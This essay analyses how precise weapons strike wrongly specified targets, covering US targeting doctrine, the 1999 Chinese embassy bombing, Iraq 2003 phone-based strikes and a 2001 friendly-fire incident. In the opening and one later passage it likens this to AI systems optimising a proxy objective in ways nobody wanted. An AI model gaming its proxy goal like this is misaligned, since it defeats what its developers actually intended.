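# Precise Execution of Mistaken Objectives: Strikes on Wrong Targets and the Same Failure in Capable AI Systems

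## How a system can do the wrong thing accurately

A system can carry out its instructions almost perfectly and still do great harm because the instructions were wrong. Someone who checked only how well it followed them would find few faults. This failure occurs in air strikes, in artificial intelligence (AI) systems that pursue a badly chosen goal, in software that acts on false information, and in mathematical proofs that a computer has checked line by line.

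A system's *specification* consists of its objective, its instructions, and the data that identify what the instructions apply to. *Execution* is carrying out that specification as given, whether by a weapon, a person or a program. An *upstream error* is a mistake that enters the specification before execution begins.

Data counts as part of the specification. An order to destroy the barracks at a certain grid reference contains a goal, an instruction and a factual claim that a barracks stands there. If the claim is false, skilled flying won't correct it. Whether an error is one of execution or specification also depends on whose task is being considered. An analyst who miscopies a coordinate has executed her own task badly and given the pilot a bad specification.

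### Accuracy and precision

Precision is how tightly repeated shots cluster, and accuracy is how close they come to the right point. A rifle with a bent sight can be precise but inaccurate, putting ten bullets through a hole the size of a coin a foot to the left of the bullseye.

Engineers take the "right point" for a guided weapon to be the aim point, the spot that somebody chose for it to hit. They usually measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle, centred on the aim point, within which half of the shots fall. A small CEP means that the weapon tends to land close to its aim point, but tests on a range can't establish whether the aim point chosen for a strike is on the right building.

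American planners go a step further. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction on estimating civilian harm, distinguishes the weapon's delivery error from *target location error*, the distance between the recorded coordinates and the true position of the intended target. Each is a radius that covers 90 per cent of cases, and the two combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

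total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

Suppose a bomb lands within 5 metres of its aim point nine times in ten, and the target coordinates are accurate to 30 metres. The total error is about 30.4 metres. A guidance kit that halves the delivery error only reduces the total to 30.1 metres, so it makes little difference until somebody surveys the target better. This calculation leaves out the chance that the building is a clinic, which would remain even if the building were located and struck perfectly.

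### Three ways to get a specification wrong

Information can be correct when it is recorded and become wrong later. For example, an analyst correctly records a building as part of a naval base, but the navy later moves out and nobody updates the entry. Such *stale data* appear to have led to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to a preliminary military inquiry, officers drew up the strike's coordinates from outdated intelligence.

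Other records were wrong from the start. A *mislabelled target* is a place or person recorded as something it is not, and the causes can be mundane. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list the faults that intelligence staff should look for in the records of protected sites: wrong coordinates for a city centre, two identification numbers for one place, a number attached to the wrong name, and the wrong code for what a building does. Under the Joint Chiefs' *Target Development Standards* (2016), a facility's database coordinates carry the warning "FOR REFERENCE ONLY", and analysts have to derive new ones if the old ones lie more than a nautical mile from the facility's centre or miss the facility altogether.

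An objective can be wrong even if every fact in its specification is right. Developers of AI systems can seldom write down everything they want (the *true objective*), so they train the system on something they can measure (the *proxy objective*), and a capable system may increase that measure in ways nobody wanted. Commanders can make a similar mistake without a computer, such as ordering a strike on a bridge that the target file describes correctly but that their own troops will need next month.

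Different checks catch these errors. A new satellite photograph can expose an outdated record, but it may not expose a wrong label, because office blocks that house different organisations can look much alike. No photograph will reveal a wrong objective. To find that error, somebody has to compare the goal with what people want, which those people may not have worked out themselves.

### From a database entry to a strike

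*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, is the main public text on how the American armed forces choose targets. Commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. It lays out a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage. A fixed target, such as a building, normally goes through the slower "deliberate" version. Staff apply the same general standards to targets that turn up during an operation, but more quickly and often in less detail.

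The process starts with an entry in the Modernized Integrated Database. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence producer, and other approved organisations use it to record each facility's identification number, position and a category code for its function. Codes for civilian schools, for instance, begin with 496. An officer outside the organisation responsible for a controlled record cannot correct a mistake in it directly and has to send that organisation a change request.

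In *target development*, the next stage, analysts build an electronic folder on what the facility does for the enemy, how its loss would affect the enemy, which parts of it matter most and what is nearby. They can test the intelligence as they do this, since they are already gathering sources. An independent reviewer then checks the folder against a documentation standard, but the folder's basic contents, including the function code, normally come from the same database. The Joint Chiefs wrote in bold type that failures of diligence at this stage can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

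*Target vetting* is the only step devoted to checking whether the intelligence is right. The command sends its request to four agencies, each of which votes: the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. A routine answer takes ten working days and an expedited one at most 48 hours. The 2016 standards give a made-up example of what vetting can catch, in which two agencies concur, one abstains, and the imagery agency concurs but wants an "Unidentified Area" on one graphic renamed "Recreation Area" and added to the concerns about civilian harm.

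Commanders can skip vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that its importance "cannot be overstated" and advised against going without it. Two years later they called it "an optional process" for targets that the commander thinks analysts may have mischaracterised, or that may serve civilians as well as the military. They argued that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take analysts away from the risky cases. This is a sensible way to ration scarce analysts, but a wrong record that nobody doubts does not look risky, so it is among the least likely to be vetted.

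As a separate guard against old information, each command limits the age of the intelligence behind its listed targets. A target that passes the limit should come off the list, and analysts should vet it again before it goes back on. Before the limit is reached, they re-vet a target only if somebody observes a significant change in its function. How much this protects depends on the limit the command picks and on whether busy staff keep to it.

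The next step after vetting is *validation*. An officer with legal advice decides whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether the law of war and the rules of engagement permit an attack. This step takes the intelligence as given, and the lawyer works from the description in the folder. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, likewise argues that legal review there could not have revealed the error as long as it relied on an outdated classification.

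Staff must also check the target against the latest *no-strike list*, a register of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. This check is mostly not independent, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff require commands to keep the list in the same database as the targets, and staff generate its core by searching for the category codes of protected functions. A search for schools will miss a school that has a military code. However, the State Department, allies and others can also report protected sites, and a command may list a site before anyone has verified it, so a school reported separately could still show up as a conflict between two records.

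The *estimate of civilian harm* starts from a target that somebody else has identified. Analysts work through five questions, the first of which is whether the target has been positively identified. The 2015 revision reworded that question to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily the analysts' job. They then look for protected places within a certain distance of the target's edge or the aim point, which depends on the weapon. If they find any, they try a different weapon or fuze, and if that is not enough, they estimate casualties. They assume throughout that the weapon works as designed. They count civilians inside the target building if the database lists it as having both military and civilian uses. If the database listed a school as a barracks, the analyst would measure outward from the school's walls and might well report a low risk.

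One rule could catch such a mistake by accident. The imagery behind the estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander waives the limit, so someone looks at a fairly recent picture of the place. But that person is checking what surrounds the target, and the Joint Chiefs state in a footnote that the rule sets no standard for refreshing the database.

At the *approval* stage, the commander accepts, rejects or changes a prioritised list of targets. By then, staff have condensed each target's folder into a brief. The intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns, especially if a long time has passed since validation, and this could allow an error to be corrected. Otherwise the commander takes the description of the target as given. The description also affects who decides. A target is referred to the defense secretary or the president when the expected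 civilian harm passes a threshold, so a false description that lowers the estimate can leave the decision to someone of lower rank.

At the *strike* stage, staff are supposed to check again whether planned targets are still accurately located and still serve the objectives, and forces seek positive identification from what they can observe. For planned targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write, these steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though they can lead to a cancellation. A crew that can see the building has some chance of noticing that the file is wrong, but a ship's crew firing a missile at distant coordinates cannot see the target.

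The number of checks is a poor guide to how much protection they give. Suppose five reviewers check records against separate sources, and each catches nine bad records in ten. One bad record in 100,000 gets past all five. If only the first reviewer tests the record and the other four assume it is true, one bad record in ten gets through. A *shared-source error* is a mistake that passes several reviews because they all rely on the same wrong record.

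### How better execution changes the mix of failures

Improving the weapon changes the mix of failures even if the files get no better or worse. Say that a share *s* of specifications is wrong, and that execution fails with probability *e*. Every job with a wrong specification counts as a specification failure. Of the remaining jobs, a share 1 − *s* of the total, a fraction *e* fails in execution. The share of all failures that come from the specification is then

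*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*)

This example uses 10,000 jobs and an *s* of 1%, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic and not an estimate for any armed force.

| Chance that execution fails (*e*) | Specification failures | Execution failures | Share from the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 4,950 | about 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | about 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 | about 99% |

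The number of specification failures stays at 100 throughout. Their share rises only because the other failures disappear. If nearly all of a military's remaining failures come from bad target files, that could simply mean its weapons now fail less often.

As execution becomes more reliable, reducing wrong specifications starts to prevent more failures than improving execution further. When execution fails half the time, halving that rate prevents 2,475 failures, while halving the number of wrong specifications prevents 25. When execution fails once in 10,000 jobs, halving that rate prevents half a failure on average, while halving the number of wrong specifications prevents 50.

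These figures don't measure harm, because the formula counts a wrongly chosen building as one failure whether or not the bomb hits it. At *e* = 50%, bombs miss about half of the hundred wrongly chosen buildings, and at 0.01% they miss practically none. The table also holds the number of jobs at 10,000, but people who have a cheap and reliable weapon may order many more strikes. The cases that follow address whether the harm itself grows, and not just the share.

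## The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its government's repression in Kosovo. Shortly before midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade. The crew's orders identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP). The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 other people.

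The crew followed its orders, and the bombs hit the assigned target. "The weapon hit what it was supposed to," an American official told the Los Angeles Times for *NATO Intelligence System May Face Review* (1999), adding that nobody yet knew why. The U.S. government later explained the error twice. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented one account in Beijing in June, which the State Department published in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). CIA Director George Tenet gave Congress the other in July, in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). Long passages of the two accounts are nearly identical, so their agreement is weak confirmation of either.

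### From a street address to coordinates

CIA officers began considering the FDSP as a target in March. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer in Washington tried to work them out using two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a 1997 American government map, none of which marked the FDSP.

The officer adapted a technique the army teaches for finding distant points by drawing lines from known landmarks. As Pickering described it, the officer started from the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from their addresses to the boulevard and assumed that the street numbers at the two ends of each line would match. The officer then used this rough numbering to estimate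 the position of number 2.

This works only if parallel streets share a numbering system, with odd and even numbers on the same sides and the numbers staying aligned even where street names change. Several of these assumptions were false in New Belgrade. The building the officer picked stood on a small side street, about 300 metres from the real FDSP.

A soldier who navigates this way can look around on arrival and correct the mistake, but a bomb goes to whatever coordinates it has. The guidance kits were accurate to about 13 metres, and the error in the target's location was more than twenty times larger, so a perfect bomb would still have hit the embassy. The kind of target also made the mistake harder to catch. Deputy defense secretary John Hamre, who testified alongside Tenet, pointed out in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999) that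 an analyst can recognise a refinery or a railway yard in a photograph by its distinctive shape, which an office block in a large city usually lacks.

### An embassy recorded four miles away

For the no-strike check, staff ran the coordinates through several databases and found no protected places nearby. They missed the Chinese embassy because it had moved in 1996 and every database that listed it still had it in Old Belgrade, about four miles away.

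Many Americans knew about the embassy's move. Diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the correct address, but the report was mainly about something else and nobody copied the address into a database. According to Tenet, the databases existed to catalogue targets, so diplomatic buildings got little attention. He also said that managers had long given database upkeep a low priority. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that Tenet had written a secret paper two months before the strike naming the state of the intelligence databases as one of his main concerns.

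The strike therefore combined two kinds of upstream error. The embassy's entry had been stale since 1996, and the building on the side street was mislabelled as the FDSP, which had never been there.

Tenet argued that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. That is probably right, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. A no-strike list can expose a bad location only when the location falls on or near a protected place. If the officer's lines had led to an ordinary insurance office, even a flawless list would not have exposed the mistake.

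### Reviews that compared the record with itself

The CIA held three meetings on the proposed target, but nobody explained or asked how the officer had located the building. The resulting file contained no warning that the location was uncertain. The CIA had no written procedure for preparing target packages because it normally advised on types of targets and left the coordinates to others. This was the first package it had proposed and assembled alone.

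The file then went to the American military's European Command and to the Joint Staff in Washington. Reviewers there asked whether the FDSP was a legitimate target, how best to attack it and who else might get hurt. They also checked the coordinates on the target's data sheet against the database, but an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which then produced the government's maps, had entered the same information into that database. The comparison might have caught a typing error, but it could not show that the FDSP was somewhere else. Both Tenet and Pickering called the process circular.

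The no-strike check had a similar weakness. Pickering told the Chinese government that the target and "no-hit" databases "were not independently constructed", so the embassy's old address had spread from one to another. Satellite pictures came from a separate source, but analysts reported seeing no flags or seals on the roof or grounds. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000), maintained that the embassy had "unmistakable symbols".

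Senior officers did not correct these failures. According to Hamre, those who approve targets normally assume that somebody has located them properly. He thought they would have challenged this one if the file had described how it was located. Pickering said people had come to trust the procedure because so many earlier locations had been right. Hamre knew of no other case among more than 900 targets in which planners had put a legitimate target in the wrong building. But that count includes only the mistakes that came to light, and a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse is much easier to overlook than one on an embassy.

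Hamre also listed 30 occasions in the campaign when NATO caused damage it hadn't intended. In ten of them, the weapon hit the right target but also killed civilians, for example when a passenger train reached a railway bridge just before a guided bomb did. Investigators had not yet explained 14 others. Of the six misdirected strikes they had explained, four, including the embassy, happened because people identified the wrong target, and two because of faulty hardware. This fits the idea that specification errors dominate once weapons become reliable, but the evidence is weak with so many cases unexplained.

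### Why another reviewer would have added little

If *k* reviewers examine a wrong target using separate information, and each has probability *m* of missing the error, the chance that all of them miss it is *m*ᵏ.

Now suppose that with probability *c* they all rely on the same wrong record. In that case they all miss the error. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *c*, they behave as before. Adding the two possibilities gives the chance that the error survives:

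*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ᵏ

The table sets *m* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.3. Both are illustrative values, since nobody has measured either for the reviews of 1999.

| Number of reviewers | All miss it, separate information | All miss it, possible shared record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 44% |
| 2 | 4% | about 33% |
| 3 | 0.8% | about 31% |
| 4 | 0.16% | about 30% |

With three reviewers, the possibility of a shared-source error raises the risk from 0.8% to about 31%. A fourth reviewer lowers it by less than half a percentage point, and no number of reviewers can bring it below *c*, which is 30% here. Making the three reviewers twice as careful, so that *m* is 0.1, also barely helps, but halving *c* cuts the risk to about 16%.

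The formula overstates the chance that the Belgrade reviews would catch the error, because it treats every reviewer as looking for it. Most of them took the location as settled and were checking other things, so their *m* was 1, whatever sources they had.

### The officer who doubted the location

One person, a fairly junior officer on loan to the CIA from another agency, had information from outside this loop. His usual duties had nothing to do with the target, but he came across the proposal by chance and remembered seeing, a few years earlier, that the FDSP was a block away from the building in the file.

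He telephoned an officer at the campaign's American headquarters in Naples on Tuesday 4 May, according to Tenet, told him about the discrepancy and said he was trying to resolve it. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his suspicion. He failed to pass it on before leaving for two days of training, and did not yet know that the FDSP was on the list of bombing targets.

He learned that when he came back to his office on the afternoon of Friday 7 May. The bombs were due to fall that night in Belgrade, at 5.46 p.m. Washington time. He couldn't reach the man he had spoken to on Tuesday, but a second officer in Naples told him that the bomber was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the FDSP headquarters. The people in Europe later said they thought he meant it was a different FDSP building, and so still a legitimate target. Nobody took the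 matter to a commander who could have called off the attack.

The officer never suspected that the building was an embassy, which may be one reason his warning carried so little weight. Accounts of his efforts differ. Tenet placed them "very late in the process", while Pickering said that the officer had doubts early on. Dejevsky (2000), in *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing*, reported that he questioned the target repeatedly and tried to keep it off the list. In a memo released in 2009, *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the CIA's disciplinary board asked why an official, whose name is redacted, had not told his supervisor on 7 May about a conversation suggesting that the target was wrong.

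Others with useful knowledge never joined the discussion. An intelligence official told Salon (1999) that nobody on the CIA's targeting team had recent first-hand experience of Belgrade. The agency's Balkan specialists followed the exchange about the FDSP electronically but did not take part directly. They later said, in the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), that they had no special knowledge that could have corrected the mistake.

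### The dispute over intent

China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, told Pickering that the Chinese government and people could not accept that the bombing was a mistake, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. China said the United States must have known where the embassy was. The Americans acknowledged that many of their officials did know, but said that none of them had taken part in reviewing the target.

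In October 1999 the British newspaper The Observer alleged that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately. The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO* summarised the report, which relied on unnamed officers. One officer, who had monitored Yugoslav broadcasts from Macedonia, said that military signals stopped after NATO bombed President Milosevic's house in April and resumed a day later from the embassy compound. A flight controller in Naples said that a map of "non-targets" had shown the embassy in its correct place. According to the report, NATO then removed the embassy from the list because it was relaying signals for the Yugoslav army.

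The American media-watch group FAIR (1999) thought that U.S. newspapers had dismissed the story too quickly. It noted that German chancellor Gerhard Schröder had publicly called NATO's first explanation inadequate, and it cited a Daily Telegraph report that the weapons had struck the embassy's intelligence section. It also pointed out that the CIA had developed only one of the campaign's 900 targets, which turned out to be the Chinese embassy.

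The British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, said he knew of "not a single shred of evidence" for the Observer's story, and NATO also denied it. Pickering had already argued in Beijing that an attack made no sense for Washington, which needed China's support at the United Nations to settle the Kosovo conflict. He also thought a conspiracy was inconceivable because the errors arose in separate parts of the government and some dated back to 1997.

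William Arkin, a former army intelligence officer who had just written a Human Rights Watch report critical of the bombing campaign, also concluded that the embassy bombing was an accident. In Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000), he suggested that the Observer's sources had confused the embassy with the Hotel Yugoslavia across the street. He believed military communications were coming from the hotel, which NATO bombed the same night. He added that NATO eventually bombed the FDSP.

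The evidence favours an accident. Arkin had little reason to protect NATO, and the CIA's internal papers, written for colleagues rather than for Beijing, also treat the strike as a misidentification. Such papers can't rule out a plot by a handful of people, and the flight controller's claim about the map contradicts the official account. The CIA's single target nomination is an odd coincidence whether or not the bombing was deliberate policy, but an agency new to the work and without written procedures was also likely to make such a mistake.

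### Sanctions, compensation and reforms

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and punished six others, including a senior officer and four managers. Some received letters of reprimand that barred them from raises and promotions for a year (Swan, *CIA-Embassy*, 2000). Tenet commended the officer who had raised doubts. China said the Americans had told it of eight sanctions, not seven, and continued to demand punishment of those responsible. A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called them scapegoats for a faulty system. Another officer later sued, claiming that his boss could have prevented the bombing by consulting people who knew Belgrade (Associated Press, *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*, 2001).

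Compensation was easier to settle. In *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, a briefing for Congress, Dumbaugh (2000) reports that the United States paid $4.5 million in August 1999 for the families of the dead and for the 27 injured. American officials called the payment voluntary to avoid admitting legal liability. In December the United States agreed to pay $28 million for damage to the embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings.

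Most of the promised reforms addressed outdated database entries like the embassy's. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the mapping agency set up rapid procedures for urgent database updates, and American officials abroad were to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened. The United States would also ask other governments where their buildings were. Waller reported in Time that State Department and Pentagon officials had started doing so within weeks, discreetly telephoning foreign missions in Washington for their Belgrade addresses.

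These measures would have saved the embassy, but not the insurance office. When he testified, Hamre was still only proposing a fix that addressed the original mistake more directly. Each target file would have to state how the analyst had found the location, and the standards for office buildings in cities would be stricter. Keeping the databases current also depended on managers continuing to pay for dull maintenance work, which Tenet called "often the first activity curtailed when resources are tight". The New York Times quoted his testimony on database maintenance in its 2026 report on the strike in Minab.

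## Accurate bombs on inaccurate coordinates: Afghanistan 2001 and Iraq 2003

The file on the Belgrade target did not indicate that its coordinates were doubtful. In Iraq four years later, American forces bombed coordinates taken from satellite phones, whose manufacturer publicly stated a margin of error much wider than that of the bombs. These attacks were among 50 hurried air strikes on the leaders of Saddam Hussein's government between 19 March and 18 April 2003, none of which killed its target.

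In *Off Target* (December 2003), Human Rights Watch investigated four of the strikes on site and found that they had killed 42 civilians. Marc Garlasco, one of the report's main authors, had headed the Joint Staff's cell for targeting Iraqi leaders during the war, so he was judging work he had taken part in. Senior military and intelligence officials confirmed the broad record of failure, according to The New York Times' *Errors Are Seen in Early Attacks on Iraqi Leaders* (2004).

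### Where the coordinates came from

Thuraya satellite phones, common in Iraq at the time, contained a GPS chip that let American intelligence track them. The manufacturer said the chip was accurate only to within 100 metres, so a caller could be anywhere in a circle of 31,400 square metres. The phone also needed a clear view of the sky, so even a perfect fix might mark a garden or a pavement, and someone would still have to work out which building the caller had come from.

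A phone's position also doesn't identify the person holding it. Human Rights Watch could not establish how Central Command, the headquarters running the war, matched phones to people, and thought Iraqi leaders might have used the phones as decoys. Central Command told its own troops in early April to stop using Thurayas because the phones had become a security risk.

| Strike | Intended target | Reported source of the location | Civilians killed |
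|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura farm, Baghdad, 20 March | Saddam Hussein | Human informant | 1 |
| Basra, 5 April | Ali Hassan al-Majid ("Chemical Ali") | Human informants | 17 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad, 7 April | Saddam Hussein and perhaps his sons | Phone intercept, backed by an informant | about 18 |
| Al-Karrada, Baghdad, 8 April | Watban, Hussein's half-brother | Probably a phone intercept | 6 |

Human Rights Watch's *Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003), the press release for the report, attributes the failures to phone intercepts and inadequate corroboration. The intercepts can explain at most some of the failures, since informants seem to have supplied the location in two of the four cases.

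The strike at al-Dura may have failed because of one mistranslated word. The informant had described Hussein's shelter as a *manzul*, which can mean a place of refuge or a bunker. A CIA officer translated it as "bunker", and the Air Force mainly used bombs designed to penetrate deep underground. Inspectors later found no bunker. Officials told The New York Times that Hussein might have been above ground, in one of the houses that survived. If so, planners had the right location but chose the wrong weapon because of the mistaken description.

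In the al-Mansur strike, four 2,000-pound bombs exploded 45 minutes after the first report. A defense official told Human Rights Watch that this left too little time to estimate civilian harm adequately. Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Staff described the result as "a site of destruction where we wanted it to be", but said there was no firm assessment of who had been there.

Some officers thought the reports had placed leaders correctly but the bombs had come too late, which would mean the data had gone stale within the hour. Other officials suspected deliberate disinformation. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 50 strikes by cause.

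Planners also learned little from the failures while the campaign lasted. On 7 April Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld played a video of the Basra strike and declared al-Majid's reign of terror over, but he was alive, and American forces captured him in August. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the system for assessing strikes was "broken" because it couldn't keep up with the fighting. If each strike had even a one-in-ten chance of success, independent of the others, 50 straight failures would happen in only about one in 200 such campaigns. The results were therefore good evidence, well before the fiftieth strike, that the method rarely worked.

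### What officials said in defence

Central Command responded to the report by saying it had chosen targets with "extreme caution in a meticulous process", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answering questions that week about children killed in Afghanistan, called the military's vetting "exquisite", though not perfect. These descriptions fit the planned strikes better than the leadership raids, which staff had rushed. The raids were also exempt from a rule requiring Rumsfeld's approval for planned strikes likely to kill 30 or more civilians.

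Others defended the gamble. "In a real fight, you go with what you've got," one senior officer told The New York Times. The CIA still maintained in 2004 that Hussein had probably been at al-Dura and possibly at al-Mansur. One military leader said the strikes had at least "demonstrated U.S. resolve and capabilities."

There is a reasonable case for the gamble, because killing Hussein on the first night might have shortened the war, and even a small chance of that could be worth a great deal. Human Rights Watch accepted that the law permits attacks on military leaders if the expected advantage outweighs the civilian harm. Weighing the two requires a rough estimate of the chance of success and of how many people live nearby, but in at least some of these strikes staff hadn't properly worked out the civilian toll. The military analyst Edward Atkeson, who also thought the strikes legitimate in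 concept, told RFE/RL that a circle with a radius of 100 metres in a city might contain 500 people.

### The error budget

Air forces had understood the problem for years. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) tells staff to treat total inaccuracy as an "error budget", to which each source of error contributes, and to make sure that poor coordinates don't waste a good weapon. If the errors are independent and scatter evenly in all directions, their CEPs combine by the same right-angled-triangle rule as the 90 per cent radii:

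CEP_total = √(CEP_location² + CEP_weapon²)

Test results for the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), the satellite-guided bomb used at Belgrade and al-Mansur, fit this well. Larratt (2001), in *An Examination of the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM)*, reports that the bomb was required to achieve a CEP of 13 metres, including an allowance of 7.2 metres for error in the target's location. In tests that included such an error, it achieved 8.7 metres. Removing the location error with the formula leaves 4.9 metres for the bomb itself, consistent with the measured value of "less than 5 meters". Larratt, a naval officer, concluded two years before the Iraq war that the coordinates had become the main limit on accuracy.

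A second formula turns a CEP into the chance of landing within a distance *r* of the intended point:

P = 1 − 2^(−(*r*/CEP)²)

When *r* equals the CEP, the exponent is −1 and the chance is one half, as the definition requires. When *r* is twice the CEP, the chance is 1 − 1/16, or about 94%. The table sets *r* to 20 metres, roughly close enough to hit a particular house.

| Location error (CEP) | Weapon error (CEP) | Combined CEP | Chance of landing within 20 m |
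|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 10 m | 100.5 m | 2.7% |
| 100 m | 1 m | 100.0 m | 2.7% |
| 10 m | 10 m | 14.1 m | 75% |

A better weapon again makes almost no difference, but making the target's coordinates ten times more accurate raises the chance of a hit from one in 37 to three in four.

These figures are too pessimistic for the phone strikes, because Thuraya's 100 metres was a limit, not a CEP. If 95% of fixes fell within 100 metres, the CEP of the location would be about 48 metres. A bomb with a CEP of 13 metres would then land within 20 metres of the phone about 11% of the time, and so would a bomb that hit its coordinates exactly.

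Dropping several bombs helps less than it seems to when they all rely on the same coordinates. At al-Mansur, all four bombs would have shared any error in the coordinates, just as reviewers working from the same bad record share its errors. A bigger explosion can make up for a poor location, but only by destroying more of the neighbourhood. Human Rights Watch suggested considering armed Predator drones instead because their crews can see the target, although people watching live also misidentified targets at Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021.

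### A new battery near Kandahar

The error budget covers only random scatter. The U.S. Air Force classifies blunders separately and warns that the usual statistics are valid only if blunders have already been removed. A blunder killed American soldiers and their allies in Afghanistan on 5 December 2001.

That morning, American special forces and Afghan fighters under Hamid Karzai held the village of Shawali Kowt, north of Kandahar, and were calling in air strikes on Taliban positions across a river. An Air Force controller was using a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the enemy's coordinates. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, gives a senior defense official's account of what happened next.

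The controller had already calculated the latitude and longitude of a Taliban position in minutes and seconds for a Navy jet. The crew of an approaching B-52 needed decimal degrees, so he repeated the calculation and recorded the result. His GPS receiver's battery then died, and when he replaced it, the receiver displayed its own location, as it was programmed to do. He didn't know about this feature and gave those coordinates to the bomber.

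The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gives the same explanation, also from unnamed officials. Neither account explains why the controller didn't use the position he had recorded. General Tommy Franks, who ran the war, said in PBS Frontline's *Friendly Fire* only that he suspected that bad coordinates had been sent from the ground or entered in the aircraft.

The 2,000-pound JDAM landed among Karzai's fighters, about two kilometres from its intended target. Early reports treated this as a malfunction or a miss. The Daily Cardinal's *Errant 'smart bomb' kills 3 U.S. troops near Kandahar* (2001), for example, said the bomb had "missed its Taliban target". If the battery account is right, the bomb went to the coordinates the controller had given.

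Three American soldiers died. *Defense Department Report, December 5* gave the Pentagon's first count of Afghan deaths as five. PBS Frontline later put the number at 23 or more, and the Los Angeles Times at about 25, a figure that Karzai's brother confirmed and a Central Command spokesman said he had no reason to challenge. Flying glass cut Karzai's face on the day he became Afghanistan's interim leader.

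The defense official called the error "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and blamed poor training. Better training would help, but so would a receiver that showed no coordinates when it came back on, or a rule requiring the bomber's crew to compare each target with the position of the unit requesting the strike. That comparison would have exposed the mistake at once, without any intelligence about the Taliban.

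### How precision amplifies a mistake

If planners choose the wrong building and a bomber aims at it, a weapon with a CEP of 100 metres lands within 20 metres of the building about 3% of the time. A weapon with a CEP of 5 metres lands outside that distance only about once in 65,000 attempts. The chance of hitting a wrongly chosen building is the chance of choosing it multiplied by the chance that the weapon lands where it is aimed. Better guidance raises the second probability towards one without changing the first. Precision amplifies an upstream error in this sense, but it doesn't create the error or seek it out, as an AI system optimising a flawed objective can.

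The next table uses the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, with one bomb for each and 1% of the aim points wrong. A hit again means landing within 20 metres.

| Weapon's CEP | Wrongly chosen buildings hit (of 100) | Bombs that miss a correctly chosen building (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | about 3 | about 9,630 |
| 20 m | 50 | 4,950 |
| 10 m | about 94 | about 620 |
| 5 m | practically all | fewer than 1 |

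Harm at the wrongly chosen buildings therefore grows, as does their share of the failures, but the fall in stray bombs is far larger. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on what the strays would have hit and on how much worse it is to hit the wrongly chosen buildings. A bomb that strays into an empty field hurts nobody, but one that misses a wrongly chosen house in a crowded district may kill the neighbours instead.

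The Basra strike shows how inaccuracy can spare people by luck. According to a resident, whose account fits the craters, one laser-guided bomb missed and hit a road a few hundred metres away. Another hit the intended building and destroyed the family homes on either side, where all 17 victims died. If the second bomb had missed as widely as the first, they might have lived, though it might have killed other people.

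Large warheads make this protection less reliable. *Disappearing the Dead* (Conetta 2004), a study of the Afghan and Iraq wars, puts the chance of an incapacitating injury at 83% for unprotected troops within 100 metres of a 2,000-pound bomb. A weapon with a CEP of 100 metres has an even chance of landing within 100 metres of its aim point, so a much less accurate bomb might still have caused heavy casualties at Shawali Kowt.

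Commanders also adapt to inaccurate weapons by dropping more of them. With a CEP of 100 metres and independent errors, 25 bombs give an even chance that at least one lands within 20 metres of the aim point. If the aim point is the wrong building, that building now has an even chance of being hit, and the other bombs fall around it.

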